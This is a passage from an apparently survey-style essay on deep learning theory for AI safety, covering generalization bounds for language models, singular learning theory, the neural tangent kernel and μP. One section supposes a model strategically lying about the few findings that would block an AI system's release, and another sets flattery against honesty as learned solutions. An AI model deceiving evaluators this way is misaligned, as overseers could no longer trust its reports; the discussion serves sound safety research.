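This bound treats true and random labels differently, as it should. Anyone with the training pictures can recover their labels from a network that memorized them. For CIFAR-10, 50,000 random labels contain about 166,000 bits, so on average the network's file must be at least that large. The formula then gives a gap of at least 107 points, which is vacuous. A network trained on true labels has no such minimum size. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that limits the CIFAR-10 error rate of a network with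 millions of parameters to 16.6 percent, with at least 95 percent confidence.

He also shows that models other than neural networks can memorize noise. A polynomial with powers up to 150 can fit pure noise perfectly. If training penalizes the higher powers more heavily, the same polynomial will fit simple data with a simple curve.

The blog post is right about VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability, but Zhang and colleagues' experiment does not undermine bounds based on file size. They wrote that nobody had yet found a precise sense in which these enormous networks are simple, but file size is a good candidate.

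Nagarajan and Kolter's result is harder for Wilson to answer, and he doesn't discuss it. In their linear example, nearly all of the classifier's file would be memorized noise. Deleting the noise makes the file tiny and the bound small, but the bound then applies to a different classifier. They argue that it therefore can't fully explain why the original works. Wilson does respond to a more general version of this objection. He says that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that some recent bounds for language models don't require this kind of compression. A bound on the compressed network is still an incomplete explanation of the original, but it may be good enough as a guarantee, because a company could use the compressed network instead.

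Wilson also reports that larger networks can often be compressed into smaller files after training than smaller networks can, but says that researchers are only beginning to understand why. Without an explanation, developers can't use the theory to predict how a new design will generalize until they have trained the network and seen how far it can be compressed.

By 2026, according to *Quick Paper Review*, nearly all independent AI safety researchers had long ago given up on a theory that would explain deep learning, except perhaps three or four research groups. Developers who only want a limit on the error rate can get one more easily by testing the network on held-out data. If a classifier gets 11 percent of 10,000 held-out pictures wrong, the limit is 12.2 percent, which is tighter than 16.6 percent and requires no theory of neural networks. Dziugaite and colleagues note that such a test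 explains almost nothing about why the network works. But it is just as much a guarantee, under the same assumption that new pictures will come from the same source as the old ones.

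## Tighter bounds for language models and what they guarantee

Bounds for neural networks have improved greatly since 2017, and some now cover language models with billions of parameters. Most, like the file-size bound Wilson favors, rely on the trained network being simple in some sense.

### How compressing a model gives a bound

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for modern networks with many more parameters than training examples, using a two-class version of MNIST. Bounds based on VC dimension were already vacuous for a network with just 72 units in its first layer.

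They started from the idea that a network may not need its exact weights. If small random changes to the weights hardly affect the training error, most of the decimal places are unnecessary. So they searched for a wide region around the trained weights in which networks still did well on average. If *Q* is the distribution of weights in that region and *P* is a distribution chosen before training, the bound is roughly

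*R*(*Q*) ≤ *R̂*(*Q*) + √[(KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(*n*/δ)) / 2(*n* − 1)].

KL(*Q*‖*P*) measures how far *Q* is from *P*, and a wider region generally makes it smaller. The resulting upper bounds on the error rate were 16 to 22 percent, while the measured error on held-out data was about 3 percent. The bounds applied only to a network that draws new random weights for every prediction.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) extended the file-size approach to language models. As before, the bound for a network that takes *C* bits to store is its training error plus about √(0.69*C*/2*n*).

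A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1/8, for example, gives a loss of 3 bits. The formula only works for a loss with a maximum, and this loss has none because a probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. The researchers therefore mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing over the *V* tokens in its vocabulary. If α = 0.1 and *V* = 50,000, every token gets a probability of at least 1 in 500,000, so the loss can't exceed 19 bits.

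The formula also requires independent examples, and neighboring tokens are not independent, so the team counted each document as one example. This made *n* much smaller, so the file had to be extremely small. They trained only a short list of numbers and used a fixed random recipe to turn it into changes to the network's starting weights. A computer can recreate the recipe and the starting weights from a random seed, so the file needs little more than the seed and the list.

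For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the upper bound on the share of next tokens predicted wrongly was 96.41 percent. Random guessing would be wrong 99.99 percent of the time, so the bound is barely non-vacuous. The compressed model was also much worse than ordinary GPT-2. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token instead of 4.35, and it often wrote ungrammatical text.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead of documents, using a theorem that allows each token to depend on the ones before it. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the compressed model file could be far larger, so they only had to round the weights of published models to about 2 bits each. The bound on next-token errors was 47.5 percent for LLaMA2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and 58.3 percent for the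 70-billion-parameter version.

The larger model did worse because its larger file adds more to the bound. At 2 bits per parameter, the file is about 140 billion bits, so the formula adds √(0.69 × 140 billion / 2.4 trillion), or 20 percentage points, compared with only 6 for the smaller model.

When the bound counts tokens, it limits the average loss if each next token in the training text were drawn again, with everything before it unchanged. For the training sentence "She put the cup on the table", the bound covers "shelf" in place of "table" but not a new sentence. Lotfi and colleagues argue that a model still can't do well by memorizing, because many different tokens could plausibly come next. They also estimated this loss for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9 percent correlation with the models' accuracy on other tasks.

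### A bound of 1.8 nats

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a tighter bound on the same quantity. It covers models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget.

For *N* parameters stored at *b* bits each and *D* training tokens, the complexity per token is

*c* = (*N*/*D*) × *b* × ln 2,

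plus a negligible term. The gap between the training loss and the loss on redrawn tokens is then at most

*c* ln *V* + *s*√*c* + √(2*c*) + *q*.

Here *s* measures how much the actual losses differ from those expected under the model's own predictions, and *q* is the loss added by rounding the weights.

In the paper's example, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so ln *V* is about 11. With 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, *c* is about 0.10, which the paper rounds to 1/9. Both *s* and *q* are about 0.1. The losses are in nats, which use the natural logarithm; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

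| Term | Source of the cost | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| *c* ln *V* | Complexity, multiplied by the loss from random guessing | 1.22 |
| *s*√*c* | Variation in the loss | 0.03 |
| √(2*c*) | Mixing in uniform guesses | 0.47 |
| *q* | Rounding the weights | 0.10 |
| Total | | about 1.8 |

The training loss in such a case is about 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing at random among 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 nats to choosing among 45. A model that knew nothing would be choosing among all 50,000, so the bound is loose but still guarantees that the model does much better than random guessing. The 2024 method would give a looser bound, because its main term grows with √*c* rather than *c* and would be at least 2.6 nats here instead of 1.2.

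Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They rounded the weights to 4 bits. Rounding did not work properly on the 12-billion-parameter model, so they left it out, and they had to interpolate between intermediate versions for the two smallest models. Among the models they kept, larger ones had better bounds. The gap shrank because the losses varied less and rounding did less damage. The two largest terms did not shrink, because bits per parameter and tokens per parameter stayed the same.

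They suspect that the complexity also falls as models grow, and they estimated it without counting weights. Suppose two people have identical untrained networks, and one sends the other the training text a token at a time. Both networks train on each token after it arrives. The better the networks predict the next token, the fewer bits it takes to send, so the total number of bits is the sum of the losses during training. The receiver ends up with both the text and the trained model. Subtracting the number of bits needed to send the text using the finished model leaves an estimate of how much information the model contains. For the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, while the amount of training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters. The resulting bounds were worse than those from rounding, but the trend suggests that this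 estimate of complexity would fall below the one from rounding at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not cover whole new passages and that the small amount of information in models remains unexplained. They add that the loss on natural text may be the wrong thing to bound, and that the quality of what a model writes may matter more.

### Certifying the model people use

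Most of these bounds cover a rounded or compressed version of the model rather than the original. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds the original's error by comparing it with a simpler model that has a good bound. The original can be wrong only where the simpler model is wrong or where the two disagree. If the simpler model's error rate is at most 10 percent and the two disagree on 3 percent of inputs, the original's error rate is at most 13 percent, plus a margin for sampling. Disagreement is easier to measure than error because it takes new inputs but no labels. The paper applies the method to image classifiers and to versions of two language models, GPT-2 and the smaller DistilBERT, that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive.

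*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) divides the space of possible inputs into regions and counts the training examples in each. It reports non-vacuous bounds for 30 unmodified ImageNet classifiers with up to 600 million parameters. One classifier had an error rate of 20 percent on held-out pictures and a bound of 30 percent. Bazinet and colleagues call its bounds vacuous. Both claims may be right, because this kind of bound improves with more data, and ImageNet has 1.2 million training pictures, far more than some of the datasets Bazinet and colleagues used contain.

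A bound can also be limited to what a developer adds to an existing model, such as a prompt. There are *V*^*L* possible prompts of *L* tokens from a vocabulary of size *V*. With 50 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 100 examples, a bound that treats all prompts alike is 164 percentage points above the error rate measured on the examples, so it is vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gets non-vacuous bounds by favoring some prompts over others before seeing the data.

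Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this for a now-common kind of training in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. They first trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in the usual way. They then taught a second copy to imitate the first while changing only a small set of numbers, and rounded each number to one of five levels. The file needs to store only these numbers, because the original model was fixed in advance. By the formula, a 1,000-byte file adds about 8 percentage points for the 456,000 training problems in mathematics.

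The second copy kept 84 to 97 percent of the first one's performance. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. One weakness is that the proof assumes the original model was chosen independently of the training problems. That is hard to check when the problems are public, because the model may have already seen them.

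These bounds are much better than those of 2017, but ordinary testing is still hard to beat. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) base a bound on how many features a sparse autoencoder finds active in a model. They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the model's test results would give a tighter bound, but defend theirs as a way to explain why the model generalizes.

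### What an average leaves out

Even if theorists eliminated the gap altogether, so that a developer could work out the average loss on new text exactly from the training loss, the developer would still know very little about whether the model was safe.

One reason is that rare events barely affect an average. With the smoothing described above, the loss on a single token can't exceed about 13 nats. Failing completely on one token in a million would therefore add at most 0.000013 nats to a model's average loss, which is less than 1/100,000 of the 1.8 nats in the example. The bound therefore can't be used to tell this model from one that never fails.

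The loss also measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it behaves. A model that accurately predicts the next line of a recipe for nerve gas gets a low loss. Lotfi and colleagues found that the chat versions of LLaMA2 had worse bounds than the original models, because conversational training had made them worse at predicting ordinary text. A developer who chose models by this bound would reject the chat versions.

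A bound on the rate of harmful answers would be more useful. Yet even a guarantee of no more than one in a million would allow 100 harmful answers a day from a model that handles 100 million requests a day. That may be acceptable for insults, but not for help with attacking a power grid. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million would also take about 3 million test requests, even if the model failed none of them.

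All of this assumes that future requests resemble the test requests. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail if the data in use differ from the training data, unless developers have labeled examples from the new conditions. With such examples, the file-size term disappears from the formula, leaving only Hoeffding's inequality, so the developers are again relying on a test. Zhu and colleagues also exclude live software tools and other environments that change between training and use, where many AI agents work.

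Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal suggest monitoring for unfamiliar inputs, because the number of active features rose sharply when they gave models random noise. But this could miss a request that leads a model to do something terrible if the request is written in ordinary text.

The alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) pointed out a deeper problem in its 2025 research agenda. The team hopes to prove that certain training methods would make a model honest in all but a small fraction ε of cases. Standard learning theory treats the exceptions as random draws from the data, but a sufficiently advanced model might be able to choose them. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about a new AI system and gives ten false answers. If the ten are random, most will probably concern details. But with the same 1 percent error rate, a model with the goal of getting the system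 released could lie about the ten findings that would have stopped it.

UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single answer is decisive, though it says high-stakes uses need something more robust. Average-case bounds are more useful where each mistake does little harm and mistakes are about equally harmful. For example, a company that adapts a model to write database queries could use Zhu and colleagues' method to guarantee a minimum accuracy before deploying it, as long as the kind of queries doesn't change.

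### Predicting which solution a network learns

Two networks can do equally well on the training data but work differently inside, and so behave differently in new situations. Some researchers now want learning theory to predict which one training will produce and explain how the data influence this. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers need such a theory because most alignment methods work by changing the training data.

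They draw on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. It applies to models in which many settings of the parameters give the same behavior, as in neural networks. The theory assigns each solution a score of approximately

*n* × loss + λ ln *n*,

where *n* is the number of training examples and a lower score makes the solution more probable. The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity. In a textbook model where every parameter matters, it is half the number of parameters. It is lower if the weights can change in many directions without affecting the loss, a kind of flatness that Dziugaite and Roy also relied on.

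For example, a model might learn to tell people the truth or to tell them what they want to hear. Suppose flattery is simpler, with λ = 10 and a loss of 0.101, while honesty has λ = 50 and a loss of 0.100. With 10,000 examples, flattery has the lower score, about 1,102 against 1,461, so it is more probable even though it fits the data slightly worse. Honesty becomes more probable at around half a million examples, and with a million it scores about 100,691 against 101,138 for flattery. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a simple, misaligned solution could similarly win for part of training, even if the intended one fits the data better.

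This comes closer to what safety requires than a bound on average loss, because it concerns how a model will behave outside its training data. But the evidence was thin when Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues wrote in February 2025. Most of the theorems are about Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible settings of the parameters, whereas developers train a network by adjusting one setting step by step. The two methods need not favor the same solutions. In experiments with small language models, the theory had been a useful guide to how internal structure develops. Those models learned which words tend to follow each other before they learned longer patterns such as nested parentheses. Their paper also discusses the objection that such a theory may be intractable for large models.

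UK AISI is optimistic about singular learning theory and included it in the Alignment Project, its program for funding outside research. The project's agenda for the field, *Learning Theory* (August 2025), asks how the optimizer, architecture and data affect whether a model becomes helpful or deceptive. According to the agenda, safety arguments based on average behavior give little assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare, unsafe states. It also asks whether one of the older tools, a PAC-Bayes or compression bound, could limit the chance that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) still works.

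The agenda rightly presents these as research questions. One is whether measuring the local learning coefficient during training can predict when a model's honesty will suddenly change.

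## The neural tangent kernel and infinite-width theory

The usual way to find out what a deep network will learn from its training data is to train it. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that, for an infinitely wide network, a formula can give the trained network's output on any input without training it. Some safety researchers hoped the formula would help them predict which rule a network would learn when several fit the training data. But the formula describes a network whose internal representations stay fixed during training, and real networks rely on changes in their representations to learn.

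### Training as regression with a fixed kernel

A network's output *f*(*x*; θ) depends on the input *x* and on the list of parameters θ. If training moves the parameters only slightly from their starting values θ₀, a straight-line approximation is accurate:

*f*(*x*; θ) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ₀) + ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Here ∇*f* lists how fast the output changes as each parameter changes, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The approximation is linear in the parameters, but it can be a complicated function of the input.

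Suppose there is one training example, *x*₁, with the right answer *y*₁. With squared error as the loss and a learning rate η, the fraction of the gradient that each step uses, one step changes the parameters by −2η(*f*(*x*₁) − *y*₁)∇*f*(*x*₁). Putting this into the approximation gives the change in the output at any input *x*:

Δ*f*(*x*) = −2η × (*f*(*x*₁) − *y*₁) × *K*(*x*, *x*₁), where *K*(*x*, *x*₁) = ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) · ∇*f*(*x*₁; θ₀).

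The neural tangent kernel (NTK), *K*, measures how similar two inputs are under the network's initial parameters. If *K*(*x*, *x*₁) is large, correcting the output at *x*₁ also changes the output at *x* a lot, and if it is zero, the output at *x* does not change.

The approximation uses only the gradients at θ₀, so *K* stays fixed and we can add up the effects of all the steps. If the output starts at zero everywhere and training continues until it fits the example, the result is

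*f*(*x*) = [*K*(*x*, *x*₁) / *K*(*x*₁, *x*₁)] × *y*₁.

With many examples, the formula becomes

*f*(*x*) = Σᵢⱼ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) (*K*⁻¹)ᵢⱼ *y*ⱼ,

where *K*⁻¹ is the inverse of the table of kernel values between training examples. This is kernel regression, which statisticians studied long before deep learning.

In the taxi model, where fare = *w* × distance, the gradient with respect to *w* is just the distance, so *K*(*x*, *x*′) = *xx*′. From one receipt, a 2-mile ride for 6 dollars, the formula predicts (5 × 2)/(2 × 2) × 6 = 15 dollars for a 5-mile ride. With a kernel that falls off quickly as the difference in distance grows, such as *K* = exp(−|*x* − *x*′|), the same receipt would give a prediction of only 30 cents. Someone who knows the kernel can therefore work out how the model will extrapolate beyond its training data.

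### How width freezes the kernel

In a real network the gradients change as the parameters do, so the kernel changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that this change disappears as the layers get wider. A small network shows why:

*f*(*x*) = (1/√*m*) Σᵢ *v*ᵢ*w*ᵢ*x*.

Unit *i* multiplies the distance by *w*ᵢ, and *v*ᵢ is the weight on its output. (Leaving out the ReLU makes the network easy to solve exactly.) Every *w* starts at 1. Half of the *v*'s start at 1 and half at −1, so the units cancel and the output starts at zero. The kernel is

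*K*(*x*, *x*′) = (1/*m*) Σᵢ (*v*ᵢ² + *w*ᵢ²) *xx*′,

which starts at 2*xx*′. If we train on the 2-mile receipt in very small steps, the network ends up charging 3 dollars a mile whatever its width, and the kernel grows by a factor of √(1 + 9/*m*).

| Width *m* | Increase in the weights that grow | Increase in the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111% | 135% |
| 100 | 16% | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.045% |

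At width 10,000, the 5,000 units that raise the fare get stronger and the other 5,000 get weaker. Each change is tiny, but the 10,000 changes add up to 3 dollars a mile.

The theorems cover fully connected networks of any depth. As the hidden layers widen without limit, the kernel of a randomly initialized network approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the kind of unit and the spread of the starting weights. In this limit, the kernel also stays constant during training. The proof of constancy assumes units smoother than ReLUs, but Jacot and colleagues doubted that this assumption was essential and used ReLUs in their experiments. After 200 training steps, the kernel of a network of width 500 had visibly grown, while at width 10,000 it had hardly changed.

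The theory also predicts the order in which a network learns. We can split its errors on the training data into patterns, the eigenvectors of the kernel table, each with a number λ. The error in a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−λ*t*), where *t* is the training time. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found λ = 0.0457 for the top pattern, which was nearly the same for every digit, and 0.00108 for the next, so the network should correct the error in the top pattern about 42 times as fast. Patterns with a small λ are often noise, which helps explain why stopping training early can reduce overfitting.

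### A formula for what networks prefer

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a summary from the 2022 MATS program under alignment researcher John Wentworth, explains why neural tangent kernel theory might matter for safety. Suppose developers train a game-playing agent to reach a coin that is always at the end of the level. If they move the coin, the agent may go to either the coin or the end of the level. Both goals fit the training data equally well, so the outcome depends on which one the network was more inclined to learn. The summary calls this inclination the network's prior.

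Infinite-width theory gives a formula for this prior. On average, an infinitely wide network ends up with the same answers as Bayesian inference that starts from a particular prior and updates on the training data. Under that prior, the log probability of the answers *y* to a set of inputs is

−½ *y*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*y* + a constant.

An answer pattern of size 1 lowers the natural log of the probability by 1/(2λ), so patterns with a large λ are more probable. For example, the log falls by 0.05 for a pattern with λ = 10 and by 5 for one with λ = 0.1, which makes the first about 140 times as probable. To predict how a network will generalize, a researcher can compare several possible sets of answers to new inputs and see which is most probable alongside the training answers.

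The kernel itself is easy to calculate in simple cases. For an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, and inputs of length 1 separated by an angle whose cosine is *u*, it is

*K* = (2*u*/π)(π − arccos *u*) + (1/π)√(1 − *u*²).

This kernel equals 2 for identical inputs, about 0.32 for inputs at right angles, and 0 for opposite ones. The summary suggests using such a kernel to check whether a network would treat a lion in the snow as more like a husky in the snow or a lion in the grass. It also expresses hope for theorems showing that a network is very unlikely to learn certain search algorithms.

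According to the summary, the theory had so far taught alignment researchers "not too much." In its example, with inputs spread evenly along a line, most of the patterns were sine waves, and a question like "is this network deceptive?" is hard to express in terms of sine waves.

In the comments, one of the summary's writers trained a three-layer ReLU network on five data points and compared it with the formula, which gave the highest probability to a tall spike that the trained network did not have. The writer was confused and suspected a mistake in the code or in their understanding of the theory, so the test is weak evidence about the theory. But it suggests that other alignment researchers could not yet readily use the formula.

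### Why no new features appear

By then alignment researchers had debated a more basic problem. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, pointed out that the units inside an infinitely wide network of this kind do not change during training. (GP stands for Gaussian process, a related description of infinitely wide networks.) In the taxi network, the weights moved by 1.5 percent at width 10,000, and the movement shrinks toward zero as the width grows. Real image classifiers develop units that respond to curves, wheels or faces, but in the infinite limit such a unit would have to be there by chance before training starts.

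Radford Neal, who studied infinitely wide networks with random weights in the 1990s, had already called the limit "disappointing" because its units do not represent hidden features of the data.

The lower layers do learn in one sense. Jacot and colleagues noted that the changes in individual units shrink as the network gets wider, but together they still have a significant effect on the output. In the taxi network, half of the kernel comes from the first-layer weights, although that layer doesn't learn a new way of representing its inputs.

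The post argued that such a network can't do meaningful transfer learning, in which developers train a network on one task and then fine-tune it on another, often with much less data. Transfer usually works because the network learns features from the first task that it needs for the second. But if the kernel never changes, training on the first task changes only the network's starting output on the second. If a network had learned to output "yes" for pictures of cats, that training would help on a second task with the same answers, but it would hurt if the new task was to output "yes" for pictures without cats.

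One commenter objected that features might be combinations of many units, which could change even if no single unit did. The post's author agreed that the combinations that follow the network's output do change, but replied that the kernel stays the same, so the network learns the next task the same way as before.

The commenter also pointed out that kernels had performed about as well as real networks in the experiments so far. If kernels couldn't learn features, features would have nothing to do with good performance, which seemed implausible. The author answered that those experiments used easy tasks that people could already solve without neural networks. Harder tests took a lot of computation because kernel regression needs a value for every pair of training examples, and ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures form more than 800 billion pairs.

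Another comment, *NTK doesn't learn features*, gave a different reason why an infinitely wide network doesn't learn features, which is that it already starts with enough of them to represent any function. A reply objected that the ability to represent any function is basically unrelated to the ability to learn features. That seems right, because a method that can fit any function may still need an impractical amount of data to find the right one.

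Features provably don't change during training in the neural tangent kernel limit, but it takes experiments to find out whether real networks perform well because their features change.

### Where kernels fall behind

The evidence since then mostly supports the 2021 post. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reports that kernel theory often overestimates how much data networks need, citing *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas et al., 2022) and other work. Theorists have also proved that networks can learn some functions from fewer examples than kernel methods need. These functions typically depend on only a few directions in a large input space, and a network can turn its units toward those directions.

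Chizat and colleagues showed this in an experiment that the 2026 paper reproduces. They trained a network with 200 units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the network's output by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved. Theorists call the first kind of training rich and the second lazy. The kernel describes lazy training, which can also happen in networks of finite width.

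Lazy networks also fail to reproduce some sudden changes in ability. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, starts to get new ones right. Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) studies this with sums that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and reports that infinitely wide networks in the kernel regime do not grok, at least on tasks of this kind. It suggests that grokking happens when the network can reduce its loss further only by learning the right features. This is a serious gap for safety, since abrupt new abilities are among the things people would most like to predict.

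Kernel theory accurately predicts the test error of linearized networks and reproduces double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as models get larger. There is also evidence that language models stay close to the linear approximation during fine-tuning, which could matter for safety because developers use fine-tuning to shape how a model behaves.

### Did alignment researchers neglect theory?

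In August 2023 the dispute resumed in the comments on a post critical of interpretability. A commenter called interstice argued that most alignment researchers knew too little about academic "grand theories" of deep learning such as the NTK. The commenter suggested that if the kernel explained, say, 80 percent of a model's behavior, interpretability researchers could concentrate on the other 20 percent.

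Richard Ngo thought a theory of deep learning would have to connect networks to the structure of the real world, and he doubted that the NTK could help much with that. He asked whether anyone had used it to explain why a language model can do one real-world task but not another. interstice knew of no such explanation, but added that nobody had tried the obvious first step of working out what kinds of functions are easy to learn with the kernel of a transformer, the usual design for language models.

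Another participant brought up a language model trained on sequences of Othello moves. Researchers had found that the model represented the board internally and used that representation to choose its moves. Under kernel theory, units that track the board would have to be present in the random starting network, and interstice agreed that they would be extremely rare.

So interstice may have been right that alignment researchers neglected the theory, at least in the sense that nobody had done the calculation for transformers. But the Othello example is a good reason to expect the calculation to leave out much of what makes language models interesting.

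### Dividing by the width instead

The kernel result depends on the factor 1/√*m* in front of the sum. This factor keeps the starting output at an ordinary size, because a sum of *m* random terms, some positive and some negative, is typically about √*m*. Dividing by *m* instead makes the starting output shrink toward zero as the network gets wider, and it also forces the units to change. In the taxi network, many tiny adjustments no longer add up to 3 dollars a mile. At any width, the weights that grow have to do so by about 148 percent, and the kernel more than triples.

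Because the kernel changes during training, theorists can't treat training as kernel regression. They instead follow the distribution of the weights across the units. This approach is called mean-field theory, after a method in physics that replaces the interactions among many particles with their average effect.

LawrenceC, an alignment researcher, traces the history in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (April 2026). Around 2018, four groups worked out the mean-field limit for networks with one hidden layer, but for several years it was unclear how to extend it to deeper networks. Meanwhile, a team at Google Brain was studying how signals pass through deep networks with random weights, and confusingly called this mean-field theory too. Greg Yang, who worked with members of that team, built on its methods in the Tensor Programs papers.

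Yang's framework treats a network's calculations, including the steps of training, as one sequence of simple operations on matrices and vectors. His theorems give the limit of such a sequence as the width grows. In 2021, Yang and Edward Hu used the framework to compare ways of scaling the starting weights and learning rates with width. Apart from scalings that make training diverge or have no effect, every scaling either keeps the features frozen, as in the kernel limit, or lets them change. Among those that let the features change, they recommended maximal update parameterization, or μP.

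### Carrying a learning rate from small models to large ones

μP turned out to solve an expensive practical problem. Developers have to choose a learning rate and other settings before training, and trying many values on a very large model costs too much. They would like to tune a small model and copy its settings, but with ordinary scaling the best learning rate depends on the width.

In a taxi network with no factor in front, *f*(*x*) = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ*w*ᵢ*x*, each *w* starts at 1, half of the *v*'s start at 1/√*m*, and the other half start at −1/√*m*. The kernel starts at (*m* + 1)*xx*′, so the first training step multiplies the error on the 2-mile receipt by 1 − 8η(*m* + 1). With a learning rate of 0.001, that step removes 81 percent of the error at width 100. At width 10,000, the same learning rate overshoots and makes the error 79 times as large.

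Dividing the learning rate by 100 would fix the overshooting but leave the wide network in the lazy regime. μP also shrinks the last layer's starting weights and sets each layer's learning rate so that the features keep changing as the network gets wider. The best learning rate then stays almost the same across widths. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* illustrates this with transformers of different widths trained on Wikipedia articles. Under ordinary scaling, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider, but under μP it hardly moved. Other researchers have since extended the method to networks of different depths.

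Infinite-width theory does not fully explain why copying a learning rate from a small model to a larger one works so well. The theory applies to infinitely wide networks, while the width of a real network is far smaller than the size of its dataset. Copying works only if the best learning rate stabilizes at modest widths, and researchers have just begun to explain why it does.

LawrenceC reviewed *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* skeptically, then partly revised that verdict a few days later after reading more of this work. Mean-field theory and Tensor Programs had built on each other over several years and made predictions that held up in practice, which LawrenceC had not given the field credit for. When young people who prefer mathematics to engineering ask what to study, LawrenceC now plans to suggest this line of work first, but still thinks a theory that explains why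 networks generalize, or which features they learn, is far from established.

A reader replied that μP seemed useful for training networks but unlikely to lead to a deep understanding relevant to safety. LawrenceC agreed that μP is probably not theory's main application to safety, and had mentioned it only to show that theory can have practical successes.

μP is a clear example of work that is useful outside AI safety. Developers can use it to choose a learning rate for a large model, but not to predict whether a model trained to collect a coin at the end of a level will pursue the coin or the end of the level. It also makes large models cheaper to train well, whatever their developers intend to do with them.

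### Kernels computed after training

Other researchers kept the kernel but dropped the infinite-width limit. They calculate the kernel from the gradients of an ordinary network after training and call it the empirical NTK. This kernel reflects the features the network has learned, so the objection about frozen features doesn't apply, but they have to train the network first.

In *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* (2025), Jennifer Lin asks whether the kernel's top patterns correspond to features a person could interpret. Lin had no theorem suggesting they would, since real networks usually train outside the lazy regime. The first tests used small networks whose features researchers already knew.

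One of these networks added two numbers, *a* and *b*, from 0 to 28 and gave the remainder after dividing by 29. After grokking, such a network uses sine and cosine waves to find the answer. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) found that the kernel's top 56 patterns matched waves in *a* and *b* separately, while the next 56 matched waves in *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the second group scored 26.5 for the waves in *a* + *b*, and random patterns scored 1.8.

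The top 56 patterns follow from a symmetry in the inputs and were there before training. Lin suggests that someone might therefore have predicted from the kernel that the network would use waves. But the waves in *a* + *b*, which the network needs to get the answer right, emerged only during training, and the match improved fastest around the time grokking began. The kernel helped track how the network learned the solution, but there is no evidence that it could have been used to predict that solution.

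Lin then tested the kernel on a small language model, Gemma-3-270M, using 1,024 passages from simple stories to look for patterns that matched grammatical features of the word the model predicted next, such as whether it was a noun. Lin compared the kernel with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a model's internal activity varies most, and allowed each method 25 patterns per layer. The score was the chance that a passage with the feature ranked above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The kernel scored higher on 13 of 14 features, including nouns (0.994 against 0.964) and plurals (0.799 against 0.718).

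These results are encouraging, but the method is still far from being a safety tool. Most of the gains were small, and principal component analysis is a fairly weak competitor. Lin did not compare the kernel with sparse autoencoders, because the dataset was probably too small to train one. As Lin points out, the results are also only correlations, since nobody has yet changed one of these patterns to see whether the model behaves differently. Lin hopes the method could eventually show when a model acquires a particular feature during training. For safety, that feature would need to be something like an intention to deceive, and examples of that are much harder to label than examples of nouns.

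Memory is another obstacle. Lin estimated that storing the gradients for 1,000 inputs, 100 million parameters and 100 possible outputs would take 40,000 gigabytes, and avoided this with a method that finds the top patterns without storing the full table of gradients. In *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2023) note that the full kernel's memory use grows with the square of the product of the number of inputs and the number of outputs. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and ten categories, that would be 250 billion values. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) reduces the computing resources needed by replacing the dataset with a smaller synthetic one and compressing the gradients.

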